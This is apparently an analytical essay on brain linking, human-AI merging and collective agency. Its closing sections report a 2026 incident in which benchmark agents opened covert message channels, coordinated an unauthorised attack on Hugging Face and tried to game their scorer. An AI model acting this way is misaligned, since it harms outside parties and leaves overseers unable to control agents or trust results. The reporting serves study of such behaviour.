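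Annas (2000), in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths*, based the prediction on history. He wrote that people have repeatedly labelled their enemies as subhuman to justify killing them, and that the Crusaders even made killing unbelievers a holy act. This is good evidence that people can commit genocide but weaker evidence that enhancement would cause it, because the killers and victims in these cases belonged to the same species and hardly differed biologically. Genocides have depended much more on war, propaganda and governments willing to organise them than on biological differences. A real difference in ability might make the propaganda more convincing, but that isn't enough to call genocide "predictable".

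The argument also changes when applied to brain links. Children inherit altered genes but not their parents' implants, so the children of linked parents would be born unlinked, and people could move between the groups. That makes two hostile species less likely. Uploads carry more of this risk, since a copy would keep its links. The draft treaty would cover neither case, because neither involves an embryo. A similar ban on brain implants would be much harder to defend, because the same devices help paralysed patients.

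The fear of a first strike is more plausible than the prediction of slavery, because each side only has to suspect that the other might attack, and neither has to despise the other. Garrido's advice to kill any society that became an organism with its own brain would give such an organism, if it ever existed and had aims of its own, reason to fear people like him. Talk of inevitable genocide could have the same effect, even if the speakers want to prevent one.

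### Warwick's cows and chimpanzees

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, considers the same division from the perspective of enhanced people. In 2002, a surgeon implanted an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm. Warwick used it to operate a robotic hand across the Atlantic and exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system. He has predicted that people who refuse such upgrades will become a "sub-species". In Boran's *Irish Times* article *Where man and machine will meet*, Warwick asks why augmented humans should listen to ordinary ones, and dismisses the idea that the two groups would make a deal.

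Warwick's *Homo Technologicus* (2016) limits the claim to people whose brains or nervous systems are linked to technology that takes them well beyond normal human performance. Glasses, pacemakers and even electrodes for Parkinson's disease don't count. He asks whether these enhanced people would regard the rest of us as we regard cows or chimpanzees, and points out that the decision would be theirs.

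Warwick is one of very few people who have tried anything like this, but his experiments don't support the prediction. He reports that he soon came to regard his first implant, a simple radio tag, as part of himself, but this doesn't show that his attitude to his colleagues changed. His nerve implant let him steer a wheelchair and change the colour of some jewellery, abilities that are unlikely to change anyone's values.

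The comparison with cows is also imperfect. Intelligence alone doesn't determine how the stronger treat the weaker, since people are equally intelligent in countries where they eat cows and in places where they revere them. Unlike cows, ordinary people could also argue their case and sign contracts, though a much faster mind might not have the patience to listen.

### Whether enhanced minds would count for more

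The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that enhanced people would be mistaken to claim that they mattered more than the unenhanced. In his view, being a person is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what people owe each other has full moral status, and reasoning better does not raise it, just as a professor has no greater right to life than a postman.

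Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, replied in 2013 that a moral status higher than a person's is probably possible. A stone has no moral status, a mouse has some, and a person has more. A mouse can't understand what makes persons special, so we shouldn't expect to understand what would make "post-persons" special. If they existed, they might be justified in sacrificing us for sufficiently important ends, just as many people think researchers may sacrifice mice. Agar concluded that we should avoid creating them.

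Agar's pattern is too short to be strong evidence. A child who grows steadily between the ages of four and twelve will not keep growing until forty. But his practical worry still applies even if Buchanan is right about morality, because merged minds would only have to believe that they mattered more. Slavery persisted even though slaves had the same moral status as their owners.

The philosopher Russell Blackford bases moral status on capacities and vulnerabilities rather than species alone. This suits a world with different kinds of minds better than the approach of Annas and colleagues, who tie human rights closely to membership of the human species. On Blackford's view, people outside a collective would keep their moral status when others joined it, because their capacities would be unchanged. An upload might have no rights under a strict species view, and would have little reason to respect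 a system that excluded it.

This debate mostly overlooks a further problem, which is how the law should count people who merge into a collective mind. If the law counted a million merged people as one person, a single unmerged citizen would have as much say as all of them, and people would be penalized for joining. If it counted them as a million, the collective could outvote its neighbours with a million identical votes, and a collective that could copy itself could add votes until it had a majority.

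### How far the law would help

The law already protects weak people from strong ones, and merged minds might want to preserve that protection. A collective that allowed the seizure of ordinary people's property would set a precedent that a larger collective could use against it. Even a selfish collective therefore has some reason to uphold the law, as long as there are several collectives and none can be sure of remaining the strongest.

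One precedent in international law is the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention, which restricts changes to the human genome and, according to *Germline engineering and human rights*, is notable among binding treaties for protecting the species as well as individuals. A similar treaty could guarantee that nobody has to merge, or limit what employers may demand. Sotala and Valpola ask whether governments should restrict merging so that job seekers don't feel forced into it. But they expect merging's military and economic value to make governments reluctant to restrict it, and they doubt that a ban would work if the gains were large and the practice hard to detect.

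If the merged have a 1 per cent advantage, the unmerged fall below a third of the population after 70 periods. If everyone has a vote and amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, the unmerged can block amendments only until then. Their best chance to secure legal protection would therefore come while they were still numerous, but many of them would see no need for it at that point.

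### Merging as a defence

Warwick's answer to the danger was to join the stronger side. He gave the same advice about machines in Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), arguing that the way to stop them from taking over is to become more like them. Elon Musk has since built a business on this idea. He co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and in 2020 he summed up its mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". Musk argues that people are already partly merged with their phones but are limited by how slowly they type with their thumbs, and that a direct link between brain and computer would let them keep up with artificial intelligence.

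One objection to this defence is that it may cause the loss it is meant to prevent. Warwick himself writes in *Transhumanism* (2016) that a person wearing computerised glasses remains autonomous, whereas connecting someone's nervous system to a network allows their autonomy to be compromised. He asks whether it is acceptable for people to become "mere nodes" on an intelligent machine network. Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who replaced enough of their brain might not survive the process.

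Whether the objection succeeds depends on what people want to protect. Someone who mainly fears being killed or left destitute might reasonably accept some loss of independence, but a person who fears losing control of their own mind would gain little from handing over part of it early. A device that only carries signals out of the brain, such as one that moves a cursor, is much less of a threat than one that can write to it.

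A faster connection to a computer doesn't make a person think any better. A weak chess player with a direct link to the board would move faster but still lose. If the link also supplied the moves, the player would win, but it would be unclear what the player contributed. In a competitive world, somebody would eventually try using the machine without the person. Merging can protect people from being replaced in this way only if the human brain still contributes enough to justify including it.

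### Something plus a brain

In reply to warnings that machines might replace humanity, Principia Cybernetica Web states that "something plus brain will be always greater than just something". It argues that evolution keeps and builds on instruments that have proved their worth. But evolution also discards things that stop being useful. Cave fish have lost their eyes, and Wheeler's worker ants lost their wings.

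Chess supported the formula for a while. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people played with computer assistance. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. As the programs improved, such players had less and less to add. Today, someone who overrules a top program usually makes its play worse.

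For other tasks, the best summary of the older evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments tested this. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and are now mostly out of date, but the pattern counts against the formula because AI has become the stronger partner in many more tasks.

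A more recent study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows why involving a person can make an AI's results worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave almost 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The language models alone identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group without them. Many users left out important details or failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and better ones might ask better questions. The result could also lend some support to Musk's argument, because the trouble lay partly in the communication between person and machine.

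The 2025 results of the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening were more encouraging. Radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists without it. But the trial did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether adding a human brain to a system improves on the system alone, as the formula claims.

The formula becomes harder to satisfy as machines improve. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person who checks its answers corrects half of its 10 mistakes. The person gains 5 cases, so the checking helps only if they wrongly change fewer than 5 of the 90 correct answers. If the machine gets 99 right, correcting half of its mistakes gains only half a case per hundred on average, so to help, the person must wrongly overrule it less than once in about 200 cases. Few people are that careful, and a person who almost never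 intervenes may stop paying attention.

A person who stepped in only when sure to improve the result would never make it worse. In that limited sense, the formula could remain true forever. But people take time and need to eat, so a competitor without people could win even if its answers were slightly worse.

People still contribute something that these studies take for granted, which is the patients' wish to get well. However good a machine became at medicine, it would need to know what patients wanted in order to serve them. That makes people indispensable to a system built to serve them, but not to one with other aims. Principia Cybernetica Web also infers that people will always remain in control, but this would not follow even if the brain always added something, since horses added a great deal to farming for thousands of years without ever controlling the farms.

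## How close technology is to joining brains

Whether it would be good to become a merged mind, or dangerous to live alongside one, matters in practice only if someone can make one. Sotala and Valpola explain in some detail how that might happen, starting with an operation that surgeons have performed since the 1940s.

### A split-brain operation in reverse

The corpus callosum, a band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, connects the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, a patient may be unable to name an object that only the right half has seen, because the left half usually controls speech. The patient can still pick out the object with the left hand. Sotala and Valpola take this to mean that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one skull. They reason that adding fibres between two brains should therefore join two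 minds into one, though they think this would take at least millions of connections.

Later evidence has weakened the premise. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two split-brain patients. The patients could report, in speech or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view, but they couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto concluded that the operation had divided their perception but not their consciousness. One explanation is that deeper connections, which the surgeon leaves intact, keep the mind whole. If so, linking two people's cortices might let them share what they see without making them one person.

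Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are a natural case of connected brains. Their skulls are joined, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that one can see through the other's eyes. Yet they have different tastes and quarrel like other sisters. Researchers have published few formal tests of the twins, and someone who thinks minds can merge could say that the bridge is in the wrong place. Still, their brains have had a lifetime to grow together, and the twins remain two people.

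Sotala and Valpola see a drawback in direct links between brains, even if they work. A brain seems able to support only one stream of conscious attention, so two merged people could attend to only one thing at a time. Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. Each person would first get used to their own, which could take months or years. People could then connect their exocortices through a standard interface, much as strangers who have learned the same language can talk as soon as they meet. The connected exocortices would pool memories but keep several streams of attention separate.

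Uploads would be easier to connect, since linking two simulated brains is a software problem. But nobody has uploaded a human brain. In 2024, scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, but a working copy would require more than the diagram. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

### Three assumptions about the cortex

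Sotala and Valpola assume that the whole cortex runs variations of a single algorithm. If so, engineers building an exocortex would need to copy only one brain circuit, rather than hundreds of different ones, which would be hopelessly complicated. The best evidence Sotala and Valpola give for this assumption comes from young ferrets, which they misidentify as kittens. Surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that area came to respond to images. Adult humans can also learn to perceive images through a display that stimulates the tongue.

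Cortical areas share a layered structure and most of their cell types. However, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in a 2023 review that the famous cases of rewiring, including the ferrets, show areas strengthening abilities they already had rather than acquiring new ones. In 2025, Makin and other colleagues reported that in three people they had scanned before and after the amputation of an arm, the brain's map of the missing hand had hardly changed, even years later. This stability helps implants that rely on the map to read movements, but it makes an adult cortex less likely to adapt readily to a new partner. Sotala and Valpola suggest keeping parts of the exocortex permanently able to learn, so that it could do most of the adapting.

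They also assume that an exocortex could join its owner's stream of attention. They rely on a theory called biased competition, in which each cortical area could represent several things and input from neighbouring areas decides which one it represents. If you are looking for a friend in a red coat, for example, the areas that handle colour and faces strengthen each other's activity until they all represent the friend. An exocortex that followed the same rule, and had enough connections to change the outcome, would take part in this competition.

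Biased competition remains a leading theory of attention. Sotala and Valpola's step from attention to consciousness is doubtful, because it draws on the idea that people become conscious of something when activity spreads across the cortex. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of that idea against a rival theory, with 256 participants, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. Engineers could therefore build an exocortex that competed successfully for attention and still not know whether it was part of its owner's conscious mind.

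The remaining assumption is that information can move between cortical areas. Memories depend at first on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and later rely more on the cortex. Sotala and Valpola hope that an exocortex could take over memories in the same gradual way. But in a 2017 study of mice, Takashi Kitamura and colleagues found that the cortical cells that would later support a memory were already involved on the day of learning and then matured over the following weeks. If human memory works like this, an exocortex might share memories formed after it was installed but miss most of the earlier ones, unless recalling them stored them again.

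### BrainNet and the experiments around it

Experimenters have so far connected human brains in a much more modest way. According to R&D World, researchers at the University of Washington first demonstrated a connection in August 2013 and followed it with a study of six people. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* describes the set-up, in which one player could see rockets approaching a city but couldn't fire at them. A second player, about a mile away, had a touchpad but couldn't see the game. Electrodes on the first player's scalp detected the intention to fire, and a magnetic coil then stimulated the second player's brain, making their hand move. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 83 per cent across pairs.

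In 2014, a team led by Carles Grau sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France as a string of ones and zeros. The receiver saw a flash of light for a one, produced by magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex, and no flash for a zero. The link carried about two bits a minute, each a one or a zero.

BrainNet, published in 2019, connected three people playing a game like Tetris, in which a falling block had to be either turned or left alone to fill a gap. Two senders could see the whole screen. The receiver, who could see the block but not the gap, had to decide whether to turn the block.

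Each sender answered "rotate" or "don't rotate" by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different speeds. The visual cortex responds in time with a flickering light, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which light the sender was watching. A magnetic coil then passed each answer to the receiver, who saw a flash if the answer was "rotate". The receiver chose the same way, by looking at lights. The senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed.

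Five groups played 16 rounds each and made the right decision in an average of 13 (81.25 per cent), compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The experimenters also corrupted one sender's answers, and the receivers learned to rely more on the other sender using only the flashes and the results of the game.

The senders had at most four yes-or-no answers to give in each round, two apiece. The final decision contained even less information about what the receiver should have done. If both kinds of error were equally common, an accuracy of 81.25 per cent gives:

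1 + 0.8125 × log₂(0.8125) + 0.1875 × log₂(0.1875) ≈ 0.30 bits per decision

The experiment shows that people can cooperate through signals sent from one brain to another and work out whom to trust, but not that they can share thoughts. The sender's idea of how the block should fit never reached the receiver, who saw a flash and had to remember what it meant.

Not much has changed since. The review *Direct Communication Between Brains* found that even the more ambitious applications transferred only binary information. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses BrainNet as its example, and describes an "Internet of Brains" that faster wireless networks might make practical. But an old telephone line could carry BrainNet's data. The system is limited by the difficulty of getting information into and out of people's brains.

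Some newer systems transmit more. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces*, one person used signals recorded from the scalp to steer two mice with eight commands, such as turning the first mouse left and the second right. If the eight commands are equally likely, each carries three bits. The mice had electrodes in their brains, and few healthy people would accept such implants to play a game.

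*Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch* describes a later experiment that connected one person's brain to another person's muscles. A man with severe paralysis used his brain implant to close another person's hand around an object, and stimulation of his own brain let him feel how firm it was. Blindfolded, he could tell objects apart 64 per cent of the time. In another task, his brain signals moved the arm of a second person with impaired movement, and together they successfully poured from a bottle in 94 per cent of attempts. The experiment did not connect his brain to another person's brain.

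### The gap between a link and a merger

Comparing these links with the corpus callosum requires rough assumptions. One is that the BrainNet senders' four answers took only 20 seconds, which is generous to BrainNet. Another is that each of the callosum's 200 million fibres carries one bit a second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people convey about 39 bits a second in speech in each of 17 languages. The fastest speech implant published in 2023 produced 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation, so it would convey about 19 bits a second if it made no mistakes.

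| Link | Bits per second | Time to send one second of callosal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet | 0.2 | 32 years |
| Speech implant | 19 | 4 months |
| Ordinary speech | 39 | 2 months |
| Corpus callosum | 200,000,000 | 1 second |

The estimate for the callosum is the least certain, because many fibres may carry overlapping information. Even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, it would still take 14 hours of speech to convey what the callosum carries in a second.

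Comparing connections may be fairer, since an implant picks up far more activity than it turns into words. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 fibres in the corpus callosum. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from 1,024 connections to a million would take 70 years, and matching the corpus callosum would take about 120. If the number doubled every two years, the figures would be 20 and 35 years. Faster progress is possible. In 2025, engineers at Columbia University and their partners described a chip with 65,536 electrodes, although it could record from only 1,024 of them at a time.

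A merger might also need fewer connections than the callosum has. Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in 2025 that a patient with only about a centimetre of callosum left showed none of the usual signs of a split brain. But even that strip probably contains tens of millions of fibres, connecting halves that developed together. Sotala and Valpola understate the problem when they call it "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques", because surgeons must place the connections without damaging the tissue, and each brain has to learn what the other's signals mean.

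More electrodes might not make communication much faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. Their figure is lower than the one for speech partly because they count information differently. They expect someone with a large implant to communicate at the same slow rate, and suggest using a telephone instead. If they are right, Musk's plan to keep up with AI through a faster connection will do less than he hopes. A merger would have to connect brains at a stage before thought becomes so slow, and nobody knows how to do that.

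### Implants in late 2026

Very few people have an implant that lets them control a computer. A review by Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in trials up to the end of 2023. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to LatestLY, and by November it claimed more than 30. IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk* reports 36 trial participants for NEO, a Chinese implant. The worldwide total is probably in the low hundreds at most, although sales in China may now be adding to it.

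China approved the brain implant NEO in March 2026, making it the first invasive implant for controlling movement to reach routine care (Dhawan, 2026, *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*). NEO has eight sensors that rest on the brain's outer membrane, and it lets people with spinal injuries open and close a robotic glove. In July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first to receive such a device commercially. In the United States, the regulator has let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. But the implant is still experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

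Implants are now quite good at reading what people are trying to say or do. Casey Harrell, a trial participant, uses a system at home that turns attempted speech into text and moves a cursor (UC Davis Health, 2026). In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, participants used a single implant to control an avatar by attempting to speak and gesture at the same time.

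These systems mostly read attempted movements, including those of the mouth, so they don't reveal everything a person thinks. But in 2025, researchers at Stanford decoded sentences that participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy, and could sometimes detect numbers that people were silently counting. They also tested a safeguard in which the decoder ignored inner speech until the user thought of a particular phrase.

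Putting information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. A man named Thomas received five electrode arrays in 2023. Two read his intention to move and three stimulate the area that handles touch, according to National Geographic. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* describes this system, which lets him feed himself and handle delicate objects. But the sensations implants produce are still crude. A study of three men, covered in Neuroscience News' *BCI Helps Paralyzed Users Feel Again*, reports that stimulation can reliably convey the location and strength of a touch, but that more natural sensations remain difficult. No implant can give someone another person's memory or opinion.

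Older devices send signals into the nervous system in far more people. Around a million people have cochlear implants, and many of them can understand speech through only about 20 electrodes. This shows how much a brain can learn to do with a narrow signal. But implant users are still hearing speech, so their minds are no more joined to the speaker's than any other listener's.

### What the law protects

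Lawmakers have started to regulate neural data long before anyone can join minds. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

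Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, and California's excludes information inferred from other sources, such as what a person clicks on.

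These laws could stop a company from secretly selling recordings of its customers' brains. They would do much less to stop a collective mind from forming, because most of them let people consent to sharing their data. They also give little protection to someone who consents because an employer or a whole profession expects it. UNESCO's warning about workplaces comes closest to this problem, but it addresses monitoring rather than pressure to join.

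A right to have data deleted would make little sense after minds merged, because nobody could order a person to forget a memory received from someone else the way a company can erase a file. Sotala and Valpola note that someone who opened their mind to a partner would also reveal friends' secrets without the friends' consent.

Privacy laws mostly cover data taken from the brain, not stimulation sent into it. In Zohny and Savulescu's example, Sarah's partner could secretly adjust her moods without any data leaving the device. Chile's constitutional protection of mental integrity could apply here, but a law that only restricts the sale of neural data would not. A useful rule would require the wearer's permission for each kind of stimulation and give them an off switch that no other person or program could block.

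### Which fears need joined brains

No existing technology could dissolve people into a hivemind or let merged minds outcompete everyone else. Both could become realistic later, but the experiments so far give no reason to expect either within the next few years. The enhanced class that Warwick fears would require less new technology, since an implant could make people more capable without connecting them to each other. But present implants restore lost abilities, and for most tasks a healthy person does better with a keyboard.

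People could lose control over their own desires long before technology can join brains, because changing a mood takes far less information than sharing a thought. Doctors already use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, and it has occasionally made patients impulsive or euphoric. A device with one setting could therefore influence what its user wants, even if it could never convey another person's thoughts.

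The other fears don't depend on brain surgery. People can feel forced to join a network they reach through a phone, and institutions can stop needing people without reading their minds. AI agents also don't face the obstacles that make brains hard to join. One program can send another its entire stored memory in seconds, and two copies of the same model don't need months to learn what each other's signals mean.

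## Whether a network can have aims of its own

A group of AI agents may pursue only what its members or owners want, no matter how quickly the agents can share what they know. Principia Cybernetica Web similarly compares the global brain to a market and predicts that its goals "will be those of humanity". People who fear domination must assume that the system would pursue something else.

Heylighen's answer assumes that humanity's goals can be added up. Philosophers have found that this is difficult even for three people.

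### How a group can hold a view its members reject

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has beliefs and aims and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Their argument that such aims can differ from the members' own starts from a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a charity will pay for a village well only if the village needs one (P) and the charity can afford it (Q). Its three trustees vote:

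| Trustee | P: the village needs a well | Q: the charity can afford it | P and Q: the charity should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but the majority results contradict each other. The charity would have to tell the village that the only two conditions for getting a well are met, since the village needs one and the money is there, but that it won't get one.

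If the trustees voted only on whether to pay, the charity would refuse but couldn't give a reason that a majority accepts. If they voted on P and Q and let the decision follow, the charity would pay for the well, although two of its three trustees think it shouldn't. List and Pettit think groups that deal with outsiders over a long time tend towards something like the second method, because partners, customers and courts hold them to what they said before.

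Suppose there is a third condition, that the ground must be suitable, and each trustee doubts a different one of the three. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the charity builds a well that all three trustees oppose.

If each trustee were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on P and Q, the votes would clash in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. Changing how votes are counted wouldn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give a group complete and consistent views if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members equally and handles every question by the same rule. To guarantee consistency, a group must give up one of these conditions, for instance by settling some questions first and using those answers to determine the rest.

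The dilemma does not arise in a market because a market does not have to be consistent. It can supply cigarettes to one customer and nicotine patches to the next. By List and Pettit's standard it is not an agent, so Heylighen's comparison supports him as long as the global brain only matches people with things they want. But he also expected the global community to adopt binding rules, such as limits on carbon dioxide. Such rules have to be consistent with one another, and people could then be bound by a policy that most of them reject. Whether that policy counts as humanity's goal would depend on the voting procedure.

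Still, this independence is limited, because the charity's decision comes entirely from its trustees' votes and they can reverse it at the next meeting. A group that dominated its members would have to carry out its decisions even when they tried to overrule it.

### Stricter tests, and consciousness

The philosopher Bryce Huebner sets a higher standard in *Macrocognition* (2014). He would not credit a group with a mind if its behaviour merely carried out the plans of a few powerful people, as in a dictatorship, or if simple rules followed by each individual could explain it, as in a flock of birds. A ship's navigation team is a better candidate because its members each handle a specialised part of finding the ship's position. Some sailors take bearings, others pass them on and another plots them on a chart.

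Huebner's test is useful for thinking about control, whatever one thinks of group minds. If a few leaders supply a group's aims, replacing those leaders changes the aims, but if the organisation produces the aims, new leaders may end up pursuing the same ones.

Some philosophers go further and ask whether a group could be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in a 2015 paper that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists think consciousness depends on how matter is organised, so they should accept that an alien could be conscious even if its brain were divided among several detachable limbs and the parts communicated by flashes of light. It is then hard to explain why the United States isn't conscious, since its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information and the country as a whole monitors itself and responds to threats. Many readers will take this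 as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion more quickly. He defines a feeling as a goal-seeking system's reaction to something that helps or hinders it, and strong feelings as reactions to the unexpected. A global brain would have feelings in this sense, and he gives the worldwide grief after Princess Diana's death as an example. But millions of people grieving doesn't show that anything besides those people was grieving. He also sees no obstacle in principle to a web that monitors and improves itself, though he warns that people would have to stop it from developing in ways they don't want. That warning is hard to reconcile with his assurance that the global brain is not an autonomous system.

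People's ability to control a collective doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. A chess program can beat its opponent without feeling any wish to win, and a conscious country that couldn't act would threaten nobody. Ben Bariach, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, seems to have made a similar point in February 2026 when, according to Noema's *Ben Bariach*, he suggested that the "shell" of a mind may be enough. Consciousness would still matter because shutting down a conscious collective might wrong it.

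### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on what an agent collective might pursue comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a test program and bring back a string of characters as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

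About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. In its own report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorisation.

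Most of the agents that sought help had a task they couldn't do. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for ideas about an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

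The agents soon divided the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and this successor became a coordinator. On 9 July it sent about a fifth of all assignments on the board. By 11 July its share had fallen to about a twentieth, as other coordinators took over. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

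The agents also developed customs, such as vetoing a plan or asking others to hold off. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped answering. A teammate with a spare copy looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and took over when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate. Agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice. Nobody used the first version, but other agents copied the second.

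Not all of this worked well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence for consent. Others confidently predicted when their machines would next restart, and were wrong. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these AI readers may have overstated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking agents were.

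### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer received permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Another wrote, "We should obey collective", then tried to delay the experiment for two hours. It apparently gave in after a colleague argued that the result would save hundreds of others.

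The volunteers were often giving up very little, though their volunteering looks like devotion to a common cause. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen the answer to their task in a way the rules didn't allow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of helping 300 others to pass. If it agreed to the experiment, the agent would give up 0.02 expected passes for itself and produce 15 for the others (0.05 × 300). An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but one that valued another agent's pass at more than 1/750 of its own (0.02 ÷ 15) would agree. The sacrifices show that these agents gave some weight to the others, though perhaps not much.

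Agents with more to lose were more careful. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment prepared to run it, but dropped the plan minutes before submitting its answer because it had concluded that the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn. The hardest case for a sceptic is an agent that agreed to end its run while it still had a very large budget. It first objected that this would forfeit its own chance. But it too thought it was disqualified, and before agreeing it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

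### What the agents were after

The companies and the investigators disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face also believed they wanted to steal the solutions, according to a statement quoted in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026). METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them on tasks that had no solution.

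The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the collective. About 60 per cent joined mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly to find solutions or records. Nobody checked these labels in detail. METR's account still seems more likely, because many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would leave no solution to steal.

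On either account, the group's project served its members' existing aim of passing the test. An opinion piece in Common Dreams claims that each agent had one objective and that "The collective developed another." This overstates the difference, because the collective was looking for a general way to cheat that would help every agent with an impossible task, much as villagers dig a common well because each household needs water.

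It was also trying to get around a check that didn't exist. The agents believed the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Agents that already had the right answer could have just submitted it. More than a thousand agents worked on this problem for days, and a single agent that ignored the board and risked submitting its answer would have done better.

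OpenAI did not intend the agents to cooperate as they did, but its training had prepared them to. It had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. During that training, agents had occasionally learned to pass notes through channels nobody had provided, and training had reinforced the habit. Agents trained to accept work from each other may also have taken messages on the board as instructions.

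### One mind, a tribe or many copies

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026), the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group of agents to a bee colony, which he says "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, objects that the agents were more like a human tribe. Members of a swarm follow their neighbours, he says, whereas a tribe has norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and institutions that outlast them.

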